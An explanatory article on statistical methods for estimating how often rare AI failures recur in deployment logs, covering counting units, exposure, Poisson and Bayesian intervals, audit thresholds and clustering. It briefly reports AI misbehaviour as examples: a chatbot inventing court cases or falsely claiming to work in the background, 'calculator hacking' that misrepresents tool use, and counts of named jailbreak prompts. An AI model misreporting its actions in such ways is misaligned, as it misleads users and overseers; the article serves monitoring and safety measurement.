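# Estimating how often a rare failure will recur in long deployment logs

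## From a log to a count: units, exposure and the quantity to estimate

Anyone who runs a deployed AI system faces the statistical problem of estimating how often a rare failure will recur. A public chatbot, for instance, answers and logs millions of requests. In the log, the operator finds a failure, such as the chatbot inventing a court case or telling a user that it was working in the background when it was doing nothing. The operator has seen this failure a few times, perhaps once, and wants to know how often it will happen again.

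The usual tool is the Poisson model, which assumes that failures are independent, but failures in logs often are not. When a user repeats a prompt that went wrong, or a topic in the news leads many people to the same bad answer, a dozen failures may carry little more information than two independent ones. Whether or not failures are independent, the estimate starts from a count, and that count depends on choices made before any calculation about which outputs qualify, what unit to count in, and how much of the log could have contained the failure.

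### What a log contains

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents a large open log of chats collected from April 2023 to May 2024 from people who agreed to the collection in exchange for free access to a chatbot. The log holds the text and time of each exchange, the model that answered, the user's state and country, some browser details, and a hashed IP address (a scrambled network address that still allows matching).

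The service recorded turns, where a turn is one reply from the system and the smallest unit to count. Zhao and colleagues had to assemble the turns afterwards into conversations, which are sequences of turns that share one context. They matched 2,713,695 turns by text history, IP address and browser details, loosening the address rule because some users' addresses changed partway through a chat, and got 1,054,528 conversations. A stricter rule would have split the same turns into more conversations and changed every rate per conversation.

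Agents carry out a task over many steps and tool calls, so people can disagree about even the smallest unit to count. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a labelling tool built for agents' records because existing text-annotation tools don't represent steps, delegations or tool calls. If an agent makes the same forbidden call forty times in one run, the operator could count one failure or forty. Either can be right, but the operator should choose one before counting.

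Some failures leave no trace in the log. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study that collected users' verdicts on their chats, describes a conversation that looked productive and got a good rating. Only the user's note on the outcome showed that it had failed. Safeguards cause a different gap, because blocking an action limits what anyone can learn about how the model would have acted without the block, as OpenAI points out in a post on measuring alignment.

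### From a complaint to a failure mode

A complaint such as "The assistant has become strange about medicine" is too vague to count. A failure mode is a kind of unwanted behaviour defined precisely enough that two reviewers would label the same outputs. Sometimes the search for one starts before anyone complains. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog using AI judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood soured, assess whether the model had caused it, and group the cases into themes. Each theme still needs a precise definition before its cases can be counted.

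It can take several attempts to define a failure clearly enough for raters to agree on what counts. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) had this difficulty in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, although they studied mistakes by users rather than by the assistant. They read 500 conversations and drafted eleven codes, which three other coders then tried on 29 conversations. Agreement across the label sets reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One code covered users who expected the assistant to test a program, and the raters could not agree whether asking if a program "works" implied that. The team narrowed the study to eight codes with clear cases in the text, such as a web address with an instruction to fetch data from it. As usually happens, this made the count more dependable but left part of the original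 question unanswered.

Finished definitions can be very short. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and describes each in one line. "Calculator hacking", for example, means the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while acting as if it had run a search.

Behaviour that comes in degrees also needs a cut-off. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. More than 95% of the automatic ratings in its validation set fell within one level of the human rating. This is weaker evidence that a count of rare, severe cases would be accurate, because an error of one level is enough to move a conversation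 between moderate and severe.

Even experts do not always agree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who judged replies to people in distress agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. The grader that applies the definition, whether a model, a rule or a person, will make errors, and these need a separate correction.

### The invented log

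One invented log, small enough to check by hand, serves for every calculation from here on. It holds 1,000,000 turns in 100,000 conversations of 10 turns each, over ten equal weeks, so each week has 10,000 conversations and 100,000 turns. A single failure mode occurs in it, and for the moment the grader makes no mistakes. Twelve turns fail:

| Conversation | Week | Topic | Failing turns |
|---|---|---|---|
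| A | 4 | shared by A, B and C | 6 |
| B | 4 | shared by A, B and C | 3 |
| C | 4 | shared by A, B and C | 2 |
| D | 8 | a different one | 1 |

Failures that share a conversation, user, topic or cause are not independent, and together they form a cluster. For example, the six failing turns of conversation A are one cluster. An episode is a larger kind of cluster, made up of failing conversations that are close together in time and share a topic or cause. Conversations A, B and C make one episode, and D makes another by itself. The log therefore has 12 failing turns, 4 failing conversations and 2 episodes.

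Real conversations are less uniform in length. Those in WildChat average about two and a half turns, and 3.7% run past ten. The failure rate of twelve in a million turns, or about 1 in 83,000, is realistic enough. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) replays old conversations with a new model, and it puts the lowest rate this method can measure at 1 in 200,000 messages.

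### How the unit changes the answer

An operator could correctly report that 0.0012% of turns failed, or 0.004% of conversations, or 20% of weeks. Simple scaling can't convert one of these figures into another. At ten turns per conversation, scaling 12 failing turns per million would give 12 failing conversations per 100,000, but the log has only 4 per 100,000 because the failing turns cluster in the same conversations.

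OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT show the same effect at full scale. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. For signs of heightened emotional attachment, the figures were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. These figures count signs in what users wrote rather than faulty replies, but the arithmetic is the same, because a person sends many messages in a week and is counted if any one of them shows a sign. The same page also gives figures for suicide risk, 0.05% of messages and 0.15% of users, but these can't be compared in this way because the message figure includes implicit indicators and the user figure includes only explicit ones.

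The choice of unit can even reverse a ranking. Zhao and colleagues counted jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. "Narotica" occurred 3,903 times and "Do Anything Now" 2,337 times, but only 211 users sent Narotica, while 531 sent Do Anything Now. An operator who wants to reduce the number of attempts would start with Narotica, and one who worries about how widely a jailbreak has spread would start with Do Anything Now.

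Counting users is difficult because many logs do not identify them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses a later and larger release of WildChat, treats each hashed IP address as a user. It drops 3,099 addresses to remove likely shared networks, which also removes 677,000 conversations. The study acknowledges that user-level results on such data need caution.

A label for a whole conversation should also not be applied to its individual turns. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), three language models judged every turn of failed dialogues and agent runs in five datasets and rated only 4.7–11.3% of the turns as highly relevant to the failure. In the invented log, marking all ten turns of each failing conversation would raise the failure count from 12 to 40.

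### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of log in which the failure could have shown up, measured in turns, conversations or time. A rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, so a mistake in the exposure makes the estimated rate wrong too.

Calculator hacking needs a browser tool, so it cannot occur in a turn without one. Williams and colleagues divide every category's count by the same number of sampled turns, which allows comparison between categories and suits forecasts for traffic with the same mix of tools. But if the operator gave the browser to twice as many users, calculator hacking per 100,000 turns could rise with no change in the model.

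Subject matter has the same effect. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of the traffic. An average over all conversations describes neither group and would be a poor guide for a company about to launch a companion app.

Filters change the denominator too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from WildChat's 1,039,785 conversations and keeps the 478,498 in English. It then removes immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and samples 100,000 of the rest. These filters suit a study of ordinary use, but they would remove most cases of a failure that jailbreaks trigger. Williams and colleagues exclude business accounts, programmers' direct access and conversations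 with attached files, among other traffic, and say that their rates best represent what remains. The operator needs to apply the same filter to the failures and to the exposure, so a failure that a colleague happened to spot in excluded traffic does not belong in the numerator.

Time is a convenient but often bad measure of exposure. WildChat's GPT-4 service had no traffic from July to October 2023 because its hosts had suspended it for budget reasons, so the absence of GPT-4 failures in those four months is no evidence about the failure rate. The later release has huge spikes in daily conversations, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excludes everything from September 2024 onwards. The invented log avoids both problems because every week has the same amount of traffic.

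Failures and exposure also affect each other. In *MonitrLLM*, failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns and successful ones 3.12. This may be partly because longer conversations offer more chances to fail, and partly because people who get a bad answer ask again. Asking again adds a turn to the exposure and, if the new answer is also bad, another failure to the count. The invented log avoids this feedback because its conversations all have ten turns, but real logs have it.

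### Five meanings of "how often will it come back"

Even with the failure mode, unit and exposure fixed, the operator's question has at least five different answers, and they serve different decisions.

| Quantity | What it answers | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | How many turns per million fail in the long run? | Comparing two versions of the system, or checking one against a limit |
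| Expected count | How many failing turns will the next stretch bring on average? | Planning review staff; judging the total harm |
| Chance of at least one failure | Will the next stretch have any? | Releasing or pausing, where one failure is too many |
| Waiting time | How long until the next failing turn? | How fast a fix must ship; how long to watch after it |
| Conversations affected | How many conversations will contain a failure? | How many transcripts to read and users to contact |

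The expected count is the average rate multiplied by the amount of traffic, and expressing the rate as a count can change how a reader interprets it. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. They calculate that a chatbot with an assumed 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily, a figure that depends as much on the assumed volume as on the measured rate.

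For dangerous failures, the count may hardly matter. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask how likely it is that at least one of many queries will draw out, say, working instructions for making chlorine gas. They single out high-stakes risks, where one failure can be a catastrophe. An operator facing such a risk needs the probability of any failure at all, and the expected count is a poor substitute when failures cluster. The invented log averages 1.2 failing turns a week, but eight of its ten weeks had none, week 4 had eleven and week 8 had one.

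The waiting time until the next failure depends heavily on when measurement starts. In conversation A, each failing turn except the last was followed by another within five turns. After the last failure of week 4, the next came between three and five weeks later. An operator who shipped a fix at the end of week 4 and saw two weeks without a failure might have thought the fix had worked, although two such weeks are quite ordinary in this log.

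We want to use the invented log to predict the next week, which will have another 100,000 turns in 10,000 conversations. Dividing the log's totals by ten gives an expected 1.2 failing turns, 0.4 failing conversations and 0.2 episodes. Division alone doesn't give the chance of a week with no failures, or of one like week 4, because that depends on whether the log holds twelve separate pieces of evidence (the failing turns), four (the failing conversations) or only two (the episodes).

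## The Poisson model: rates, intervals and forecasts from few or no failures

The simplest approach is to treat all twelve failing turns as independent. Every turn then has the same small chance of failing, regardless of what happened in the turns around it, and the number of failures in a stretch of log follows a Poisson distribution. This assumption is hard to believe for the invented log, because conversation A has six failures in ten turns. But the model needs only a count and an exposure, and the corrections for clustering start from its results.

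### From many turns to one formula

Suppose each of n turns fails with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of failures is then μ = np. The chance that no turn fails is (1 − p)^n, which equals (1 − μ/n)^n. As n grows while μ stays fixed, this approaches exp(−μ), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −μ. The next week of the invented log has n = 100,000 and an estimated p of 0.000012, so μ = 1.2, and both expressions are about 0.3012.

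The other probabilities follow from this one. In the exact calculation, the chance of k failures equals the chance of k − 1 failures times (n − k + 1)p / (k(1 − p)). For large n and small p, that multiplier is almost exactly μ/k. Starting at exp(−μ) and multiplying by μ/1, then μ/2, and so on up to μ/k gives the Poisson formula:

P(k failures) = exp(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Only the expected number μ remains in the formula, so 100,000 turns at 12 failures per million and 1.2 million turns at one per million have the same forecast. For next week it is:

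| Failing turns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30.1% | 36.1% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

Under the Poisson model, the chance of at least one failing turn in a given week is 1 − exp(−1.2), about 70%, so about seven of the log's ten weeks should have had one. Only two did. Week 4 fits the model much worse. With 1.2 failures expected per week, a week with eleven or more should occur about once in 16 million weeks.

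### What the model assumes

The derivation needs three assumptions:

- The rate is constant, so a turn in week 9 is as likely to fail as a turn in week 2.
- Turns are independent, so one failure neither raises nor lowers the chance of another.
- Failures come one at a time. No single event, such as a bad search result that several replies rely on, produces two or more at once.

The failure rate doesn't have to be the same for every turn when only the total number of failures matters. If turns about medicine fail more often than turns about cooking, the total is still close to Poisson as long as the turns are independent and each has a small chance of failing. The mean μ is then the sum of those chances. A forecast also requires next week's turns to have the same average chance of failing as the turns in the log.

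A quick check of the Poisson model is the variance-to-mean ratio, which is the variance of the counts over equal stretches of log divided by their mean. The number of failures in n independent turns has variance np(1 − p). For small p this is nearly np, the mean, so a Poisson process has a ratio of 1. A ratio above 1 is called overdispersion. The weekly counts in the invented log have a mean of 1.2 and a variance of about 12, so their ratio is about 10.

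Some unevenness is normal even when all three assumptions hold. At 1.2 expected failures a week, about one week in eight would have three or more by chance. An operator who sees three failures in one week and none in the next therefore has no reason yet to look for a common cause.

### The rate and its exact interval

With K failures in N turns, the estimated rate is K/N, here 12 per million turns. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard error of the count is roughly the square root of 12, or 3.5. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is 5.2 to 18.8 per million. This method is unreliable for small counts. For a single failure, it gives an interval from about −1 to 3 per million, but a rate cannot be negative.

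Garwood, in *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution*, a paper from his 1934 doctoral thesis, looked instead for the true means that could plausibly have produced the count. For a 95% interval around twelve failures, the two limits are:

- the lower limit is the mean at which twelve or more failures would have a 2.5% chance;
- the upper limit is the mean at which twelve or fewer would have a 2.5% chance.

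These come to 6.20 and 20.96, so the invented log is consistent with a rate of about 6.2 to 21.0 failures per million turns. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it.

Finding the limits by trial and error is tedious, and Garwood used a shortcut through the chi-square distribution, which most statistical software and spreadsheets include. The lower limit is half the 2.5% point of chi-square with 2K degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5% point with 2K + 2. For K = 12 these points are 12.40 and 41.92. A teaching handout, *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, tabulates the results for counts up to 30, including these:

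| Failures seen | 95% interval for the expected count | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 6.30 |
| 4 | 1.09 to 10.24 | 9.15 |
| 12 | 6.20 to 20.96 | 19.44 |

In the row for one failure, which is a common case, the upper limit is about 220 times the lower limit. An operator who has seen a failure once knows that it can happen and has a fair upper limit on its rate, but almost no lower limit.

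The 95% means that, over many logs, intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time if the Poisson model holds. The percentage is usually higher because counts are whole numbers, so the limits can't hit the target exactly. Garwood illustrates this with a true mean of 15 and the one-sided 1% upper limit. That limit falls below 15 only when the count is six or fewer, which happens about 0.8% of the time.

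The excess coverage is greatest for rare failures. *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* points out that the upper 95% limit is never below 3.69, so it cannot miss a true mean smaller than that. The same page gives a simpler interval, named after Pearson, whose true coverage fluctuates around 95%. For twelve failures it runs from 6.9 to 21.0, which is close enough to the exact interval that few decisions would change. The exact interval is the better default when the operator has to show that a rate lies below some limit, because it errs on the side of caution.

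### When the log shows no failure

At the end of week 3, the invented log contained 300,000 turns and no failures. The estimate K/N was therefore zero, but this does not justify promising that failures will never occur. The rule of three puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent turns without a failure.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean turns is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean log. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is very nearly −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. The table's first row rounds 2.996 to 3.00. The two-sided upper limit for zero failures is 3.69 because it uses 2.5% instead of 5%.

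After week 3, with no failures in 300,000 turns, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was 3/300,000, or 10 per million turns. The whole log later gave an estimate of 12 per million, which is above the bound. This is consistent with a bound that fails in one case out of twenty, because at 12 per million a run of 300,000 turns without a failure still has a 2.7% chance.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. Eypasch and colleagues collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. The upper limits on that risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

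AI logs are much larger than surgical series, but the failures that matter may also be rarer. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. To lower the rule-of-three bound to that rate, the operator would need 30 million conversations without a failure.

An upper bound is a poor best guess, though. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that people who use the rule of three to compare two procedures are comparing a worst case with an ordinary estimate. They propose 0.4/n when nothing has happened and K/n otherwise. In one of their examples, two of 500 feeding tube insertions at a hospital went wrong. After a change of procedure, none of 125 did. The rule of three gives a risk of up to 2.4% for the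 new procedure and their formula gives 0.32%, compared with an estimate of 0.4% for the old one.

The paper takes the lower figure to suggest that the change had reduced the risk, which goes too far. If the risk were still 0.4%, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no trouble in 125 insertions. The formula gives a sensible single estimate of the risk, but it doesn't show how easily chance could have produced the clean run.

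### The Jeffreys estimate and the choice of prior

Another way to avoid an estimate of zero is to add a small amount to the count, as in the Jeffreys estimate, (K + 1/2)/(N + 1). Williams and colleagues use it when they turn counts into forecasts, partly because their scoring rule takes the logarithm of each forecast, which is infinite when the forecast is zero.

The extra half comes from Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each failure probability seems before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The Jeffreys prior for a probability is U-shaped, with most of its weight near 0 and 1. For K failures in N turns, it gives a posterior mean of (K + 1/2)/(N + 1), as if the log had contained one more turn, counted as half a failure. A uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible,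 gives a mean of (K + 1)/(N + 2).

With twelve failures in a million turns, the plain, Jeffreys and uniform estimates are 12, 12.5 and 13 per million, so the choice of estimate hardly matters. At the end of week 3, with no failures yet, they were 0, 1.7 and 3.3 per million. The uniform estimate was twice the Jeffreys estimate only because it used a different prior.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that supposedly neutral priors should not be the default when no events have been observed. The symmetric ones put half their weight on probabilities above 50%, which they consider absurd for most rare events. In their example, 167 patients have received a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction, and the old agent caused such reactions in 1.5 patients per 1,000. They base a prior on the old agent's record, with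 a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. The estimated risk for the new agent is then 0.022%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, compared with an upper limit of 1.8% from the rule of three.

An operator could use an earlier model version's rate in the same way, but the example also shows that a prior can strongly affect an estimate without anyone noticing. The estimate fell to a seventh of the old agent's risk after 167 patients, although the old agent would have gone 167 patients without a reaction about 78% of the time. Most of the fall comes from the shape of the chosen prior, which has much of its weight very close to zero. Anyone who reports such an estimate should include the prior and a second estimate from a different prior.

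Winkler and colleagues are more convincing when they show that a seemingly cautious upper bound can understate a risk when it is used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the posterior mean gave 5.3%, almost three times as high.

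### Waiting for the next failure

Under the Poisson model, the chance of no failure in the next t turns is exp(−λt), where λ is the rate per turn. The wait for the next failure therefore has an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/λ and a median of ln(2)/λ. At 12 failures per million turns, the mean wait is about 83,000 turns, which is a little under six days of the invented log's traffic. The median is about 58,000 turns, or about four days.

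The exponential distribution is memoryless, so if the failure rate is unchanged, the expected wait for the next failure is still 83,000 turns after two weeks without one. Those two weeks are evidence about whether a fix has worked, but at the old rate the chance of seeing no failures in two weeks is exp(−2.4), about 9%, which is too high to rule out luck.

By the rule of three, the operator would need 250,000 turns without a failure, or two and a half weeks, to exclude a rate of 12 per million. But the old rate is itself an estimate, and if the true rate was 6.2 per million, the lower end of the exact interval, the operator would need nearly five weeks. These figures assume that failures are independent. If they come in clusters separated by long quiet spells, even five weeks without a failure may prove little.

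### Forecasting with an uncertain rate

The forecast of 70% for next week treated 12 per million as the true rate. A fuller forecast averages over all the rates that are plausible given the log. The gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers with two settings, a and b, is convenient for this. When it is used as the prior for a rate, a behaves like a number of failures already seen and b like the exposure in which they occurred. After K more failures in N more units of exposure, the posterior is also a gamma distribution, with settings a + K and b + N.

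For a Poisson rate, the Jeffreys prior has a = 1/2 and b = 0. The invented log turns it into a gamma distribution with A = 12.5 failures and B = 10 weeks. Averaging the Poisson formula over this distribution gives the negative binomial forecast for the next m weeks:

P(k failures) = [Γ(A + k) / (Γ(A) × k!)] × (B/(B + m))^A × (m/(B + m))^k

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With no failures, the first and last factors are both 1, so the chance of a week without failures is (10/11)^12.5, or 30.4%. The chance of at least one failure is 69.6%, compared with 69.9% from the simpler calculation, so uncertainty about the rate barely changes the one-week forecast.

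Uncertainty about the rate matters more in longer forecasts. The forecast has a mean of Am/B and a variance of (1 + m/B) times the mean. The factor 1 + m/B is 1.1 for the next week and 2 for the next ten weeks. Over ten weeks, the standard deviation is 5 failures, compared with about 3.5 if the rate were known.

The extra spread comes from uncertainty about the rate, which all the coming weeks share, and not from clustering, though it looks like overdispersion. Given the true rate, the weekly counts still have a variance-to-mean ratio of 1. If the log had run for 100 weeks at the same rate, the factor for the next week would have shrunk to 1.01, because a longer log gives a more precise estimate of the rate. It would not remove extra spread caused by clustered failures.

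Allowing for an uncertain rate raises the chance of a week with eleven or more failures from about 1 in 16 million to about 1 in 800,000. The log had one such week in ten, so uncertainty about the rate cannot explain it. The negative binomial can also model clustered counts, in which case the gamma distribution describes rates that really do vary from week to week. The formula is the same in both uses, so a report should make clear which one it means.

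With no failures to go on, the method matters far more. At the end of week 3, these were the possible forecasts for week 4:

| Method | Failures per million turns | Chance of at least one failure in week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate, K/N | 0 | 0% |
| Quigley and colleagues, 0.4/n | 1.3 | 12% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.7 | 13% |
| Uniform prior | 3.3 | 25% |
| Rule-of-three bound, misused as an estimate | 10 | 63% |

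The two rows with priors average over the uncertain rate, while the others put a single rate into the Poisson formula. An operator with no better information could defend any forecast from 12% to 25%. Forecasting 0% or 63% would be a mistake, and 63% is the easier mistake to make because the rule of three is often the only number anyone has calculated.

### How common a new failure must be before an audit finds it

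So far the operator has known which failure to count. An audit for failures that nobody has defined yet needs a different calculation, and Williams and colleagues set one out in an appendix to their deployment-simulation study. Their hypothesis H3, which they registered before they looked at the results, was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT traffic at or above a threshold rate. The threshold follows from four numbers:

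- The audit covers about 700,000 sampled items of GPT-5.4 traffic.
- A new type of failure must occur at least 10 times in the sample before the audit can count on finding it.
- There are at most 10 new types.
- The chance of missing any type at or above the threshold may be at most 5%.

Dividing the 5% equally among ten possible types allows a 0.5% chance of error for each. This keeps the overall chance of error to at most 5%, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The threshold is then the rate at which the chance of nine or fewer occurrences is 0.5%. Garwood's method gives a Poisson mean of 20.0 occurrences, and dividing by 700,000 gives the study's threshold of about 2.86 per 100,000.

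A new failure type must therefore have twenty expected occurrences before the audit can reliably find ten. With only ten expected, the count would fall below ten about 46% of the time. Allowing for this random variation raises the requirement from 10 expected occurrences to 15.7 for a single type, and allowing for ten types raises it to 20.

OpenAI's limit for the simulation method, 1 in 200,000 messages, is lower because it applies to a different task. At that rate, a behaviour would be expected to occur 3.5 times in 700,000 items. That is enough for a rough estimate if someone already knows what to look for, but far too few for this audit.

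The audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new type, which is consistent with H3. The strength of this evidence depends on assumptions that Williams and colleagues state openly. They assume perfect recall, meaning that any type with ten or more occurrences in the sample will be found and pass review. Their only positive evidence is that the method would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, and they call this limited because that behaviour was relatively common. Catching a common failure is weak evidence that the method would find one that occurs ten times in 700,000 items.

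They also assume independent sampling, so that the number of occurrences follows the binomial distribution behind the Poisson formula. Even then, the failure mode in the invented log would probably be missed, because at 1.2 per 100,000 it has 8.4 expected occurrences in a sample of that size and about a two-in-three chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If the occurrences were clustered, twenty expected occurrences would no longer give the same confidence of seeing at least ten.

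## Why failures bunch together: topics, conversations and shared causes

Six of the ten turns in conversation A failed, far more than we would expect if turns failed independently. Something connected those failures, and the operator's forecast depends on what that was and whether it is still present.

### How one failure comes to predict another

The most direct link between failures is a shared conversation, because a chatbot generates each reply from the text so far, including its own earlier replies. If it invents a court case in its third reply, that case is part of the input for the fourth, and a user who asks for details about the case makes further invention more likely. But several failures in one conversation could also occur without one causing another. Someone who asks ten questions about an obscure area of law gives the chatbot ten chances to invent a case, whatever the first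 reply contained.

Retries can also make failures bunch together, because a user who gets a bad answer may send nearly the same prompt again. Prompt templates can repeat a failure across conversations, since a script or a jailbreak from a forum can put identical text into hundreds of them. In the WildChat counts by Zhao and colleagues, users who sent the Narotica jailbreak did so about 18 times each on average, and those who sent Do Anything Now did so about four times. These counts are of attempts, many of which may not have worked, but a prompt that works once has a good chance of working again.

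One heavy user can produce a cluster of failures even if their prompts share no template. A translator who works on medieval charters all day might account for most of a system's failures on medieval Latin, although no single conversation looks unusual. If the log has no reliable user identities, the operator will mistake these failures for unrelated ones.

When a topic is in the news, many people ask about it at once, so failures tied to that topic bunch together. Suppose an assistant gives a certain wrong answer in 1% of conversations about a particular court ruling. In a normal week, ten of the 10,000 conversations are about the ruling, so the expected number of failing conversations is 0.1. In the week when the ruling makes headlines, 300 conversations are about it and the expected number is three, which is how many failed in week 4 of the invented log. The assistant and the risk in each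 conversation about the ruling are the same in both weeks.

A software change can raise the failure rate even when the traffic stays the same. A new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or a faulty search tool can make failures more likely for every user until someone reverts it. These failures may have only their dates in common, so grouping them by topic or user may not reveal the cause.

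### Varying risk and contagion

These examples involve two mechanisms. With varying risk, failures are more likely in some parts of the log than in others, so they bunch there even though none of them affects the next, as with the news topic and the software change. With contagion, one failure raises the chance of another, as when an invented case becomes input for the next reply. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (Zanette, 2012) draws the same distinction for random events in general, which can depend on each other through a common mechanism or through cause and effect. Retries involve both, because the first failure leads to the extra attempt and the difficulty of the prompt makes that attempt risky.

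Counts alone cannot tell the two mechanisms apart. Imagine a million conversations of two turns each. Under varying risk, 1,000 of them are on a bad topic where each turn has a 50% chance of failing, and the others never fail. Under contagion, all the conversations are alike. Each turn has a 375-in-a-million chance of failing, except that a turn straight after a failure has a two-in-three chance. The expected results are:

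| Conversations in which | Varying risk | Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| only the first turn fails | 250 | 125 |
| only the second turn fails | 250 | 375 |
| both turns fail | 250 | 250 |

Both columns have 500 conversations with one failure and 250 with two. An operator who knows only how many turns failed in each conversation therefore cannot choose between the explanations.

The order of the failures is only a clue to their cause. Contagion puts more of them in the second turn, but varying risk can also produce the right-hand column. This happens if turns on the bad topic fail two times in three, about 560 conversations start on that topic, and another 375 reach it only in the second turn.

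The difference matters when the operator tries to reduce failures. Clearing the context after each failure, so that the bad reply no longer influenced the next one, would cut the total from 1,000 failing turns to 750 under contagion. Under varying risk, the total would stay at 1,000 because the user would still be asking about the bad topic. Blocking that topic would prevent all 1,000 failures under varying risk but hardly any under contagion.

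An experiment can help show whether one failure causes the next, which the log alone cannot establish. The operator takes conversations in which the first turn failed, replaces the bad reply with a good one, and has the system regenerate the second turn many times. If the second turn now fails no more often than usual, the bad reply was causing the next failure. If it still fails as often as it did after the bad reply, the cause is the topic or the prompt.

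### Words that repeat within a document

Language researchers have studied the same problem in word counts for decades. A word such as "boycott" is absent from most news stories but can appear several times in one. Church and Gale (1995), in *Poisson mixtures*, kept the Poisson model within each document but let the rate vary between documents with hidden variables such as topic, author and genre. In this model, words bunch together only because the risk varies between documents. The mixture fitted their data better than a single Poisson rate and gave better estimates of the variance between documents.

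Church and Gale measured this effect in 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989 in a companion paper, *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*. They compared 53 words that each occurred between 1,000 and 1,020 times. The 1,009 uses of "boycott" appeared in only 676 stories, but would have been spread over about 1,003 if they had fallen independently. "Somewhat" occurred 1,013 times in 979 stories, close to the 1,007 expected under independence. The variance-to-mean ratio of uses per story was about 1.1 for "somewhat", 2.3 for "boycott" and 5 for "governors".

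One of their models, which they credit to a colleague named Katz, has two settings, the share of documents in which the word could appear and its average rate in those documents. With the counts for "boycott", the model puts only 2.4% of stories at risk, with an average of about half a mention in each, so most of the stories at risk don't contain the word. If failures follow the same pattern, the failing conversations in a log are only some of those where the failure could easily have happened, and an operator who reads only the failures will underestimate how many conversations were at risk.

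Words' tendency to bunch was also fairly stable from year to year. "Boycott" was far from Poisson in every year from 1988 to 1992, and words concentrated in few stories one year tended to be concentrated the next year too. This gives some reason to hope that a failure mode's past bunching will help predict its future bunching, although a model update can change a system much faster than newspaper English changes.

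### How much a first occurrence raises the chance of a second

Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured repetition directly, without assuming any particular distribution. He split each news story into two halves and asked how often a word that appeared in the first half appeared again in the second. For "hostages" in the 1990 Associated Press stories, the counts were:

| | In second half | Not in second half |
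|---|---|---|
| In first half | 638 | 505 |
| Not in first half | 557 | 76,787 |

The word "hostages" appeared in 1.5% of all second halves, in 56% of those whose first half contained it, and in 0.7% of those whose first half did not. Church calls this change adaptation.

How much a first appearance raised the chance of a second depended far more on which word it was than on how common the word was. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally frequent in 1990, but the chance of a second appearance after a first was 27% for "Kennedy" and only 5% for "except". A story had about a 0.6% chance of mentioning Noriega, the Panamanian ruler, and about a 75% chance of mentioning him again once it had. These figures imply that about one story in 220 would mention him twice, compared with about one in 28,000 if mentions were independent. If failures are like this, their rarity is almost no guide to how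 likely they are to repeat once they have started.

Church also has a simpler method that needs no splitting. It divides the number of documents that use the word at least twice by the number that use it at least once. If we treat conversations as documents, the ratio for the invented log is 3/4, because A, B and C each have several failing turns and D has one. Under the Poisson model it would be about 0.00006. An estimate from four conversations is imprecise, with an exact 95% interval of 19% to 99%, but even 19% is thousands of times higher than we would expect if failures were independent.

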